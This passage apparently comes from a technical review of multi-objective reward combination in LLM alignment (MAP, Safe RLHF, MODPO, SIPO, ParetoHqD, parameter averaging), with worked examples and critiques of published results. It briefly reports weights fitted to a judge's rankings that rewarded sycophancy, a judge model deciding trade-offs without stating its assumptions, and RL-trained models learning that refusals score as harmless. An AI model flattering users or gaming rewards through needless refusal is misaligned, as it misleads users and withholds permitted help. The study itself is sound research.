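A more serious problem is that Z(λ) pools all the prompts. A policy must rescale its probabilities separately for each prompt, so the developer should subtract the average over prompts of log Z(x), not the logarithm of one overall average. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the average of logarithms for a closely related problem in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Wang and colleagues leave the prompt out of their proof to simplify the notation, and with only one prompt the two expressions are equal.

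With several prompts they can differ greatly. Suppose there is one reward and two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely responses. The responses to the easy prompt score 0.9 and 0.7, and those to the hard prompt score 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and always giving the better response would raise it to 0.6. For a target of 0.55, the pooled expression gives a λ of 0.5, because most of its gain comes from shifting weight from the hard prompt to the easy one. A real policy can't do that, since users choose the prompts. It would reach only 0.505 with a λ of 0.5, and would need a λ of 5.5 to reach 0.55. Even a target of 0.8 would pass the pooled test, although no policy can score above 0.6 on these prompts.

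Fixing this requires several responses per prompt, but MAP draws only one. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Pooled quantiles have the same weakness, because much of the spread in scores may come from differences between prompts. Averaging the quantiles computed within each prompt gives a target that a policy can at least approach.

### MAP on real models

Wang and colleagues tested MAP on OPT-1.3B with targets for six qualities. They aimed to raise humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to a given quantile while keeping diversity, coherence and fluency at their existing levels. The table shows the resulting levels for candidate sampling and for fine-tuning with PPO.

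| Targets and method | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 50% quantiles, sampling | 2.44 | −1.38 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 50% quantiles, fine-tuning | 2.20 | −1.80 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 60% quantiles, sampling | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 60% quantiles, fine-tuning | 2.47 | −2.26 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 70% quantiles, sampling | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
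| 70% quantiles, fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Sampling mostly moved the levels in the intended direction, but fine-tuning made the model less helpful in every case. At the 70 percent targets, helpfulness fell from −1.47 to −2.28 and coherence collapsed. MAP had classified these targets as feasible and only the 80 percent targets as infeasible.

Humour may be part of the problem. With all three targets set at the 70 percent quantile, the unnormalised weights were 12.77 for humour, 1.53 for helpfulness and 1.69 for harmlessness. Under sampling, raising the humour weight from 2.53 to 12.77 improved the humour reward by only 0.05, so the reward was already close to its ceiling. A developer who sees a weight that large should lower the target before training, because PPO will otherwise optimise heavily for a very small gain.

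A comparison on Llama2-7B-chat shows that the sampled results missed their targets too. Wang and colleagues set 80 percent targets for humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together in one run, and the same helpfulness target alone in another. Helpfulness had a positive weight in both runs, so it should have ended exactly at the target each time. Instead, it rose from −1.01 to −0.93 in the joint run and to −0.39 in the other. These results are 0.54 apart, so at least one missed the target by 0.27 or more, even though the joint targets had passed the feasibility test. Pooling the prompts or having only 16 candidates to choose from could produce such a miss.

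MAP still improved both rewards more often than random weights did. For helpfulness and harmlessness on OPT-1.3B, Wang and colleagues drew random targets above the original levels, computed λ and counted how often both rewards rose. Both rose in 55 percent of the runs with sampling and 52 percent with fine-tuning, compared with 21 and 35 percent for random weights. The sampling figure comes from only 20 weight vectors. Every target called for both rewards to rise, so nearly half the MAP runs failed to do what the company would have asked for. Solving for λ gives a good starting point, but the developer still has to measure the trained model against the targets.

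A company that can't hold all its reward models in memory can also train on one objective at a time. A single pass through the objectives did worse than training on all of them jointly, because each step partly undid the previous ones, but five passes came close to the joint result.

### One objective to maximise and floors for the rest

The managers set no target for helpfulness in their original sentence, so the developer has a constrained problem, which is to maximise one reward, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the others above their floors. Each floor gets a multiplier, a number that scales its reward in the training total. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers the general case, in which the company chooses ordinary weights for the objectives it is willing to trade off, the algorithm finds multipliers for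 those with floors, and the total is again a weighted sum.

The multiplier also measures how quickly the best achievable objective, helpfulness minus the KL penalty, falls as the floor rises. In the four-response example with β at 0.25, the multiplier for a harmlessness floor of 0.475 was 0.51, so raising the floor by 0.01 would lower the objective by about 0.005. At a floor of 0.575 the multiplier is 0.74, so the same increase would lower it by about 0.007. MAP's weights work similarly. At λ = (1.58, 1.81), gaining a little more harmlessness without moving further from the reference model means giving up 1.15 times as much helpfulness.

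Managers can use these multipliers to reconsider the floors. A multiplier of zero means that meeting the floor doesn't reduce the reward being maximised, so they could raise it. A very large multiplier means that the floor is close to the limit of what the model can do, or that the reward model penalises something harmless, as with the refusals to list the benefits of yogurt. If the rewards were standardised, the developer should convert the multipliers back to the original units and illustrate one "point" with two responses that differ by that much.

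*Safe RLHF* finds the multiplier during training. The method maximises helpfulness while keeping the average of a cost that measures harm below a limit. After each round of updates, it raises the multiplier if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The cost model also solves the problem of the arbitrary zero. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe as well as ranking pairs, and training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, which makes zero a meaningful limit.

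Safe RLHF applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding prompts from deliberate attacks on the model in the second and third. Human labellers judged 53.1 percent of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.5 percent of the final model's. New data and new reward models contributed to that fall along with the multiplier. A more direct test, with GPT-4 as the judge, compared the first round with seven fixed multipliers from 0.01 to 100. The low ones sacrificed harmlessness and the high ones sacrificed helpfulness, while 1 and 2 improved both but by less than Safe RLHF did. This is good evidence that it's hard to guess the right multiplier. At the optimum, though, a moving multiplier settles at some value, and a run fixed at that value has the same optimal policy. The test didn't include such a run, so it doesn't show that a fixed multiplier is inferior.

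Huang and colleagues avoid the moving multiplier by solving for it first, using scored responses from the reference model and the average of logarithms, and then training once on the resulting fixed reward. They also state each floor as a margin over the reference model's level on the same prompts, so "never less safe than today" is a margin of zero. A Bradley-Terry reward can carry an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which alters an absolute threshold but cancels in a margin.

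All of these floors apply to averages, so a model can have an average cost of zero even if one response in ten has a cost of 9, as long as the rest have a cost of −1. Safe RLHF started with the stricter condition that every response be safe, but relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the original. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method doesn't formally guarantee even the average limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a limit that holds with high confidence, or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. A simpler option for many companies is to set a floor on the share of responses that a classifier marks as safe, so that very mild responses can't offset unsafe ones.

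MOPO, from Agnihotri and colleagues, works directly from pairwise preferences, so it sets a floor on how often people would prefer the model's responses on each objective. To allow for errors from a finite dataset, it applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate of that rate. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone gave 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23. Another method, which writes the desired rewards into the prompt, scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20, so MOPO was better on helpfulness and humour but slightly worse on harmlessness. The 2026 conference version reports results on models with several billion parameters.

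MOPO's floors can fall during training, however, unlike the fixed minimums that managers have in mind. Because suitable values are unknown in advance, the algorithm periodically resets each floor to a fraction of the level a recent version of the model reached. If that fraction is 90 percent, three resets in a row could let an objective slip to 73 percent of its starting level. Resetting the floors helps the algorithm explore the front, but a company that has promised never to be less safe than today should keep its safety floor fixed.

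### Inferring weights from people's choices

Some managers can't name a level but can say which of two responses they would rather release. Each choice rules out some weights. In the four-response example, preferring B to A means 0.8w₁ + 0.7w₂ exceeds w₁, so the weight on helpfulness must be below 0.78. Preferring A to C means the weight must be above 0.5. A third comparison, between responses scoring (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.8), would divide the remaining range at 0.625.

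Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, keep every set of weights that fits the answers and accept a verdict only when all of them give the same winner. If a comparison remains undecided, someone has to add a further assumption about the trade-off, and Pan and colleagues want that assumption declared and logged, even if it is equal weights.

With more answers, a developer can fit the weights by logistic regression, predicting each choice from the differences in reward between the two responses. The ratios between the coefficients give the relative weights. The overall size of the coefficients reflects how consistently people chose, so it can't be used to set β.

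These choices are noisier than judgements of a single quality. In the Safe RLHF project, crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, but only 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference. Errors in the scores can do more damage. Pan and colleagues applied a fixed rule to people's own ratings of each quality and compared the result with the same people's overall verdicts. The result was the opposite of the verdict in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. This rose to 28.8 percent of the same comparisons when other people's average ratings replaced a person's own. A company that fits weights to a reward model's scores has a similar problem, because the manager who made the choice may see the responses quite differently from how the model scores them.

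AI judges can cheaply supply the choices used to fit weights. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. Three open models, guided by the constitution, ranked sets of responses, and the researchers fitted weights to reproduce each model's rankings. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution explicitly discourages. This showed up as one coefficient with the wrong sign, but would have been hard to see in a single black-box reward. Penalising sycophancy instead made the trained models much less sensitive to what users said they thought. The researchers also tried requiring every desirable behaviour to have a non-negative weight and every undesirable one a non-positive weight, with similar results.

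They then changed other weights by hand. Raising the helpfulness weight made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of request absent from training. The models only imitated the best of a fixed set of responses, which is a mild form of optimization, so reinforcement learning with the same weights might exploit flaws in the scores that this experiment didn't expose.

A judge model can also choose the weights without anyone noticing. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 pairs of responses in which each response was better on some criterion and the instructions did not specify how to weigh the criteria. In 29.8 percent of the pairs, it picked a winner without stating the assumption its choice depended on.

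### Weights that depend on the prompt

A company may care more about caution in an answer about medicines than in a limerick. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) trains a small classifier to predict suitable weights for each prompt. To create each training example, it scores a response that people preferred with every reward model, rescales the scores to sum to 1, and uses the results as the target weights for that prompt.

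That last step treats a response's score on a quality as a measure of how much the quality matters. The resulting weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scale. Suppose two reward models each give a response a score of 1, and the developer converts the scores to weights using a softmax with a temperature of 0.5, as in *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The weights are then (0.5, 0.5). Adding 1 to every score from the first reward model doesn't change which responses that model favours, but it changes the weights to (0.88, 0.12).

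Xu and colleagues found that weights derived only from normalised scores did worse than random ones in their training procedure. Their method trains a small network to set the weights, adjusting the network according to how easily the language model learns good responses under those weights. The method still uses the normalised scores as a weak guide, and it outperformed both alternatives. But weights that make training easier may not reflect the company's priorities.

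If a company sets a floor on an average over all prompts, using the same multiplier for every prompt gives the most helpfulness while meeting that floor. Different weights make sense when the company accepts different exchange rates in different situations. It can then set a separate floor for each category, such as medical questions or requests about weapons, and solve for one multiplier per floor. This leaves few enough decisions for people to review, which is hard with a network that produces new weights for every prompt.

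### How companies have combined rewards

Published accounts from AI companies describe more trial and error than calculation. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) finds no guidance on priorities in the Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues, who changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after the tension between the two became apparent. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2. *Safe RLHF* criticises this approach because developers must adjust the balance by hand for each new application.

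In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI moved part of the decision into written rules that rank possible responses to each kind of request. For example, when the model should refuse, a short apology with a statement that it can't help gets the top score of 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and any response containing disallowed content gets 1. The researchers fit weights to simple features of the responses so that the resulting score reproduces these rankings. They add that score to the output of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, train the language model on the total, evaluate it, and revise the fit if necessary. Because the two scores are simply added, the scale of the fitted score acts as the weight on safety relative to helpfulness. The researchers set that weight through the evaluation loop, since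 the written rules only determine which responses to a given kind of request are better.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the rewards measure. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that scores the response instead. It penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative. A partial answer can then score higher than both full compliance and a bare refusal. GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 on requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments. Changing the weights could not have achieved this if the reward gave no credit for a careful partial answer, so a company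 unhappy with every available trade-off should examine its scoring rules before its weights.

### What a written specification adds, and who decides

Several companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Claude's constitution, for example, covers honesty, human oversight and the handling of conflicting instructions as well as helpfulness and harm. Such a document can define what counts as harm, which weights alone cannot do. It can also forbid some responses outright, whereas a finite weight can only make them less likely, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. With an unnormalised weight of 10 on harmlessness, a response that scores one point lower on harmlessness, and is otherwise equal, becomes about 22,000 times rarer. To rule a response out entirely, the company needs a separate safeguard,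 such as a filter on the model's output.

The documents are less exact about how to balance permitted goals. Gaebler and colleagues observe that even detailed principles leave much open about how to weigh competing considerations, and that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect. If two groups of staff choose weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), averaging them to (0.5, 0.5) is also a decision about whose view counts, and it may produce a model that neither group wanted.

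Whoever is responsible for the product and its risks should therefore set the floors, after consulting the people the model will affect. Engineers can report which floors are reachable and how much each one lowers the other rewards, but they shouldn't make the decision by adjusting a number until the output looks right, a practice Hayes and colleagues criticize in the reservoir case. Managers who can't choose before seeing results can set provisional floors or pick from a small set of finished models, such as the set Kim and colleagues' method produces.

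The record of the decision should let another team recompute the weights and check whether the model met its floors. For the four-response example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Harmlessness no lower than in the current model, helpfulness as high as possible |
| Responsibility | Who approved the floor, whom they consulted, and when it comes up for review |
| Meaning of the floor | Average over a named set of prompts, with separate floors for any high-risk categories |
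| Rewards | Version of each reward model and the divisor used to rescale it |
| Current levels | Helpfulness 0.50, harmlessness 0.475 |
| Calculated result | Multiplier 0.51 with β at 0.25, or weights (0.66, 0.34) with β at 0.17 |
| Predicted levels | Helpfulness 0.82, harmlessness 0.475 |
| Measured levels | Both rewards on new prompts after training, with their margins of error |
| Changes | Any floor that proved unreachable, what replaced it, and who agreed |

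## Training a separate model for each weight vector

The most direct way to get a family of models is to train each one separately. The developer picks a weight vector w, combines the rewards into w·r, and fine-tunes the reference model on the combined reward, then repeats this from the same reference model with the next vector. Multi-objective RLHF fine-tunes with reinforcement learning, usually PPO, so a team can reuse its existing RLHF code.

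This approach takes a lot of compute because each weight vector needs its own training run. Spacing the weights 0.2 apart gives 6 vectors for two objectives, 21 for three and 126 for five. In each run, the policy generates new responses, every reward model scores them, and PPO trains a second network alongside the policy. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about 2,273 GPU hours to train Llama-2 7B at five weight vectors, or 455 hours per model. Storage is a smaller problem. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so each additional model takes up little space.

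MODPO, the version of DPO that Zhou and colleagues proposed, avoids reinforcement learning by fitting the policy directly to recorded choices.

### Deriving the MODPO loss

MODPO needs one objective, k, for which people have compared pairs of responses. The other objectives can come from any reward models, including rule-based ones. The starting point is the earlier relation between the collective reward and its optimal policy π_w:

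w·r(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Write h(y) for the log-ratio log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and s(y) for the weighted sum of all the rewards except rₖ. The left-hand side is then wₖrₖ(x, y) + s(y), and solving for rₖ gives

rₖ(x, y) = [β h(y) + β log Z(x) − s(y)] / wₖ

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ on objective k is σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. This leaves

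P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (β/wₖ) × [h(y₁) − h(y₂)] − [s(y₁) − s(y₂)] / wₖ )

The developer can compute everything in this formula. The MODPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the choice people made, averaged over the dataset. It differs from the DPO loss in that β becomes β/wₖ and the formula subtracts a margin, which is the weighted gap in the other rewards divided by wₖ. When wₖ = 1, the margin is zero and the loss equals the DPO loss.

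In MODPO, the developer trains the reward models for the other objectives once and reuses them at every weight, because the weights only multiply the rewards in the margin. The derivation therefore does not require separate reward models for different weights, although *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* criticises MODPO for needing them.

The scales of the rewards still matter, because the dataset fixes the unit of rₖ while the other rewards may have any unit. A response that scores one point higher than another on rₖ has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. MODPO never computes rₖ separately, so the developer can't divide it by its standard deviation before training, but dividing wₖ by that standard deviation has the same effect.

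### One pair in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and there are two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights of 0.5 each. The dataset records choices about helpfulness, and the response that people preferred is 2 points worse on harmlessness. The weighted gap is −1, so the margin is −1/0.5 = −2. Subtracting it adds 2, and the quantity inside σ is

0.2 × [h(preferred) − h(other)] + 2

Before training, the policy is the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The formula therefore already gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(2), or 88 percent, and there is little left to learn from this pair. The table compares it with two others. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response rises relative to the other's. It equals β/wₖ times one minus the probability that the formula gives the recorded choice.

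| Preferred response on harmlessness | Margin | Probability of the choice before training | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 2 | 12% | 0.176 |
| Equal | 0 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 2 points worse | −2 | 88% | 0.024 |

The harmlessness gap cuts the push towards the first response to about a quarter of what it would be if the responses were equally harmless, but doesn't reverse it. The optimal policy, however, may well favour the second response. Suppose 73 percent of people find the first response more helpful, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of one point. The gap in collective reward is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the log-ratio gap should end at −0.5/0.1 = −5. Relative to the second response, the first should become about 150 times less likely than it was in the reference model.

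The reversal comes from the minority who chose the second response. Out of 100 choices, 73 favour the first response with a push of 0.024 each, for a total of 1.7. The other 27 each have a push of 0.176, because the second response is also more harmless, for a total of 4.8. If the dataset holds only one choice per pair, as is common, the policy has to learn this balance from similar pairs. With little data, or with labels that never disagree, the trained policy is unlikely to match the theoretical optimum closely.

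### When the weight on the recorded choices is small

As wₖ approaches 0, both β/wₖ and the margin grow without limit, and at wₖ = 0 the formula divides by zero. With wₖ at 0.01, the quantity inside σ for the same pair becomes 10 × [h(preferred) − h(other)] + 198. A choice that goes against harmlessness now has practically no push, while a choice that agrees with it has a push of 10, a hundred times the push for an evenly matched pair at equal weights. The target log-ratio gap is still sensible at −19.7, close to the −20 that harmlessness alone would give. But the loss has become very sharp, since an error of 0.1 in the log-ratio gap changes the quantity inside σ by 1.

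A developer can avoid this by fitting the loss to choices about the objective with the larger weight, if such choices exist. Zhou and colleagues varied which objective supplied the choices and how they built the margin reward model, and none of the variants was clearly best. For a helpfulness weight of 0, they reused the harmlessness reward as the model. They had trained it with DPO, so it was already a language model optimised for harmlessness alone.

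They also describe a version for developers with no recorded choices. It labels pairs by coin toss, gives those labels a weight of 1, and puts all the real objectives in the margin. Each response is equally likely to be labelled the better one, so the loss is lowest when the quantity inside σ is zero, which happens when β times the log-ratio gap equals the gap in collective reward. Because the random labels have a weight of 1, the loss doesn't divide by a small weight.

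### Results from 2023 and 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 7-billion-parameter models. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and trained at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For long-form question answering, they used the dataset of Wu and colleagues and paired people's overall preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, at preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

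In the most controlled safety test, two published reward models labelled the data in place of humans, so the same models could score the results fairly. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF with β at 0.1 and at 0.5. It did better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn that refusing is harmless. The two methods moved equally far from the reference model for a given reward when β was 0.1, while at 0.5 MODPO had a larger lead but also moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO also had the better front when the training used the original human labels and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the results.

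On question answering, MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF in all three pairings, and later in a test with three objectives. These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers used the same reward models for training and scoring. Some models with little weight on overall preference had learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids both factual errors and omissions. The fronts also make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers scored each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the checkpoints that lay on a front, whereas a company has to choose one checkpoint.

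MODPO's compute savings are clearer. Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF, while one question-answering model took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with multi-objective RLHF. At those rates, the six safety models take 24 hours instead of 83. Gu and colleagues later found a similar ratio on a much larger dataset, with 103 hours per model for MODPO and 455 for multi-objective RLHF. MODPO reduces the compute needed for each model, but the number of models still grows with the number of weight vectors in the grid.

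### Conflicting preference pairs

DPO loss weighting is a simpler option when people have compared the same responses on every objective. It computes an ordinary DPO loss for each objective and trains on the weighted sum, so it needs no reward models. Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline, and MODPO consistently beat it.

When the two objectives favor different responses in a pair, the helpfulness loss raises the probability of the more helpful response relative to the other, and the harmlessness loss lowers it. At equal weights the two gradients cancel exactly at the start of training, so the pair gives the policy no training signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and β at 0.1, the policy moves toward the more helpful response until the log-ratio gap reaches 13.9. It stops at the same gap whether that response is slightly careless or dangerous, because the preference data don't record how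 much better one response was than the other.

Having many choices per pair doesn't fully solve this, since loss weighting averages the probabilities of being preferred rather than the rewards. In the earlier example, 73 percent of people prefer the first response for helpfulness, and 12 percent prefer it for harmlessness, where it is 2 points worse. The average is 43 percent, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of −3.0 instead of the correct −5. If the response were 6 points worse on harmlessness, the gap should be −25, but loss weighting would produce −5.5. A company that cares most about rare, severe harms should therefore avoid loss weighting.

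Conflicting pairs are common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses in 53.8 percent of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, which has ratings on five qualities, they found that at least two objectives disagreed in 12 percent of pairs when considering three objectives and in 18 percent when considering all five.

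When models were trained on equally large subsets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the pairs conflicted, the Pareto fronts got steadily worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. This happened both with MODPO and with a method that merges one DPO model per objective. At 90 percent, the merged models were hardly better than the model before alignment.

However, removing the conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs that the weights could reach. Li and colleagues suggest that the data had become less versatile. A simpler explanation is that, with two objectives and no conflicts, both sets of labels are identical, so training on either one gives the same model apart from chance. The policy learns how the objectives differ from the conflicting pairs, so a developer who deletes them loses the control that the weights were meant to provide.

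### SIPO: writing a better third response

Li and colleagues instead add a response that beats both of the originals. If the first response is more helpful and the second more harmless, a third that improves on both lets every objective agree about which response to prefer. Their method, SIPO, has the model write these responses itself:

1. Train one DPO model per objective on the original data.
2. For each conflicting pair, sample new responses at several weights by combining the models' predictions for each token.
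3. Have the models list the flaws in each new response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if it scores higher than both originals on every objective. If several qualify, keep the one with the highest average.
5. Fine-tune each model to prefer the new response to each of the two originals.

The researchers obtained 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples and 369 from 582 conflicting HelpSteer examples. SIPO's Pareto front was better than those of MODPO, loss weighting and merged models on both datasets, and its average gains on BeaverTails were 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. Removing the filter in step 4 reduced performance more than removing the rewriting in step 3. SIPO gave no improvement on pairs that didn't conflict.

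Li and colleagues call the new responses Pareto-optimal, which is too strong, since a response can beat two others and still be worse than another. On BeaverTails, many probably didn't beat the two original responses. Separate reward models scored the new responses higher for harmlessness but 0.4 points lower for helpfulness. The filter may be at fault, because it uses the DPO models' own rewards. The DPO derivation requires subtracting the reference model's log-probability of a response from the DPO model's, but the filter's formula, as printed, omits this subtraction. A model tends to give high probability to text it has just written, so without the subtraction the filter would favour new responses whatever their quality. A developer who has separate reward models would do better to use them for this step.

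### ParetoHqD: fine-tuning on a few selected examples

Gu and colleagues drop preference losses altogether. ParetoHqD trains each model to imitate a small number of high-scoring responses chosen for its weight vector.

The method scores every response in the dataset on every reward and keeps those on the Pareto front. If there are too few, it sets them aside, adds the front of the remaining responses, and repeats until it has enough. For each weight vector, it then draws a line from the point with the best score on every reward and trains on the 100 responses nearest that line. With rewards from 0 to 1 and weights of (0.3, 0.7), the line runs from (1, 1) toward (0.3, 0.7). A response scoring (0.65, 0.85) lies on the line, with shortfalls of 0.35 and 0.15. These shortfalls are equal when multiplied by their weights, so with two rewards, selecting responses near the line works much like Chebyshev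 scalarization.

Fine-tuning for 200 steps with 8 examples per step goes through those 100 responses 16 times, so the model may memorise them. A second stage therefore has three of the trained models (the two extremes and the balanced one) answer 10,000 prompts. Each weight vector's model then trains on the 50 new answers that best fit its line.

The table gives results on HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, including hypervolume, the area that the models dominate. A response is collapsed if it repeats a phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

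| Method | Models | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 5 | 2,273 | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| MODPO | 5 | 514 | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 | 0.753 | 7.0% |

Generating the new answers accounts for 83.5 percent of ParetoHqD's compute, and the three models that generate them are enough for any number of weight vectors. Training one more model therefore takes only about 0.56 GPU hours. The hypervolumes are harder to compare, because eleven models can cover more of a Pareto front than five.

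Gu and colleagues blame linear scalarization for the collapsed responses, but in their own test most of the improvement came from training on a few good examples. After the first stage, 6.1 percent of responses had collapsed when the 100 examples were selected by distance from the line, and 6.7 percent when they were selected by weighted sum. With a larger training set selected by weighted sum, the share was 35.7 percent. Selecting by distance from the line did produce a wider spread of trade-offs.

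ParetoHqD also pools scores across prompts, so the selected examples may be mostly answers to easy questions. A company should test the resulting models separately on hard prompts. The method doesn't maximise a weighted sum, so its weights have a different meaning, and the multipliers calculated from a company's floors can't be used as its weights.

### When separate training is the right choice

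A company that has already derived its weights from minimum acceptable scores needs to train only one model, or a few if the first misses its targets, so it avoids the cost of training a full grid.

One model may also be enough if the objectives largely agree. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict this before training from how often two objectives disagree about which response in a pair is better and how closely their scores correlate across the reference model's responses. Both measures worked on HelpSteer, which has human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7 percent of pairs and had a correlation of 0.98, and MODPO improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77 percent of pairs, and raising one generally lowered the other.

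On UltraFeedback, which has ratings by GPT-4, the measures seemed to fail. Honesty, truthfulness and instruction following each had a correlation above 0.8 with helpfulness, yet all three got worse at every weight. Many of the models produced long, repetitive text, with responses averaging up to about 970 words. When the researchers blocked repetition during generation, honesty and instruction following improved along with helpfulness at every weight, and only truthfulness still fell. Reading some responses first can keep a developer from wrongly deciding that two objectives conflict.

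When exact behaviour at a given weight matters, Tsoi and Dönmez advise training a model at that weight, because neither the nearest existing model nor a merger of two neighbours reliably reproduced a directly trained one. Their results also show that direct training does not guarantee the intended behaviour. The table lists all eleven models they trained on a safety dataset, with one run per weight. They trained the model at weight 0 with DPO on harmlessness alone and the other ten with MODPO.

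| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

The models trained with helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 are each less helpful and more harmful than a model at a neighbouring weight, so a company that had trained only at 0.7 would have missed a better model at 0.6. Chance differences between runs may explain these results. The harm score comes from the Safe RLHF cost model, which sets the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. Only the model with no weight on helpfulness had an average score below zero. A company that required such an average would have to search between 0 and 0.1, a range that an evenly spaced grid barely covers. It should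 train one model, measure it, and use the result to choose the next weight.

A separately trained model has a practical advantage in safety work because its reward weights are fixed. Testers examine the same model that users will get, and no user can turn down the weight on harmlessness. MODPO is a sensible default for training such a model if suitable comparisons exist. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra computation when the recorded responses are much weaker than what the model could produce, because MODPO learns only from those responses.

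Separate training becomes harder to justify as the number of weight vectors grows. Lee and colleagues trained one model for all weights in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time separate models took in the same experiments.

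## Combining a few trained models to cover the other weights

A developer can train one model per objective and use combinations of these specialists in place of models trained at other weights. With two objectives, this takes only two training runs, however many trade-offs the developer wants to examine. Averaging the specialists' parameters produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either specialist. Combining their predictions requires running every specialist for every token, but it has a stronger mathematical justification.

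### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of the same starting model on each reward. They then compute

θ = m₁θ₁ + m₂θ₂ + …

where θᵢ is the full list of one specialist's parameters and the mixing proportions mᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The developer tries several sets of proportions on validation prompts and keeps the one that scores best.

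Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary networks usually produces a network that works badly. Shi and colleagues give an example from attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Attention multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so reversing the signs of both leaves the product, and the model's behaviour, unchanged. But the average of the original matrices and the reversed ones is zero. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model rarely have this problem, because their parameters stay close together. When parameters change only slightly, a network's outputs change almost linearly, so averaging the parameters roughly averages the outputs.

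Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses:

1. On every reward, an averaged model does at least as well as the same average of the specialists' reward levels. In other words, it is at least as good as sending each prompt to a randomly chosen specialist.
2. The averaged models include a Pareto-optimal one for every trade-off.

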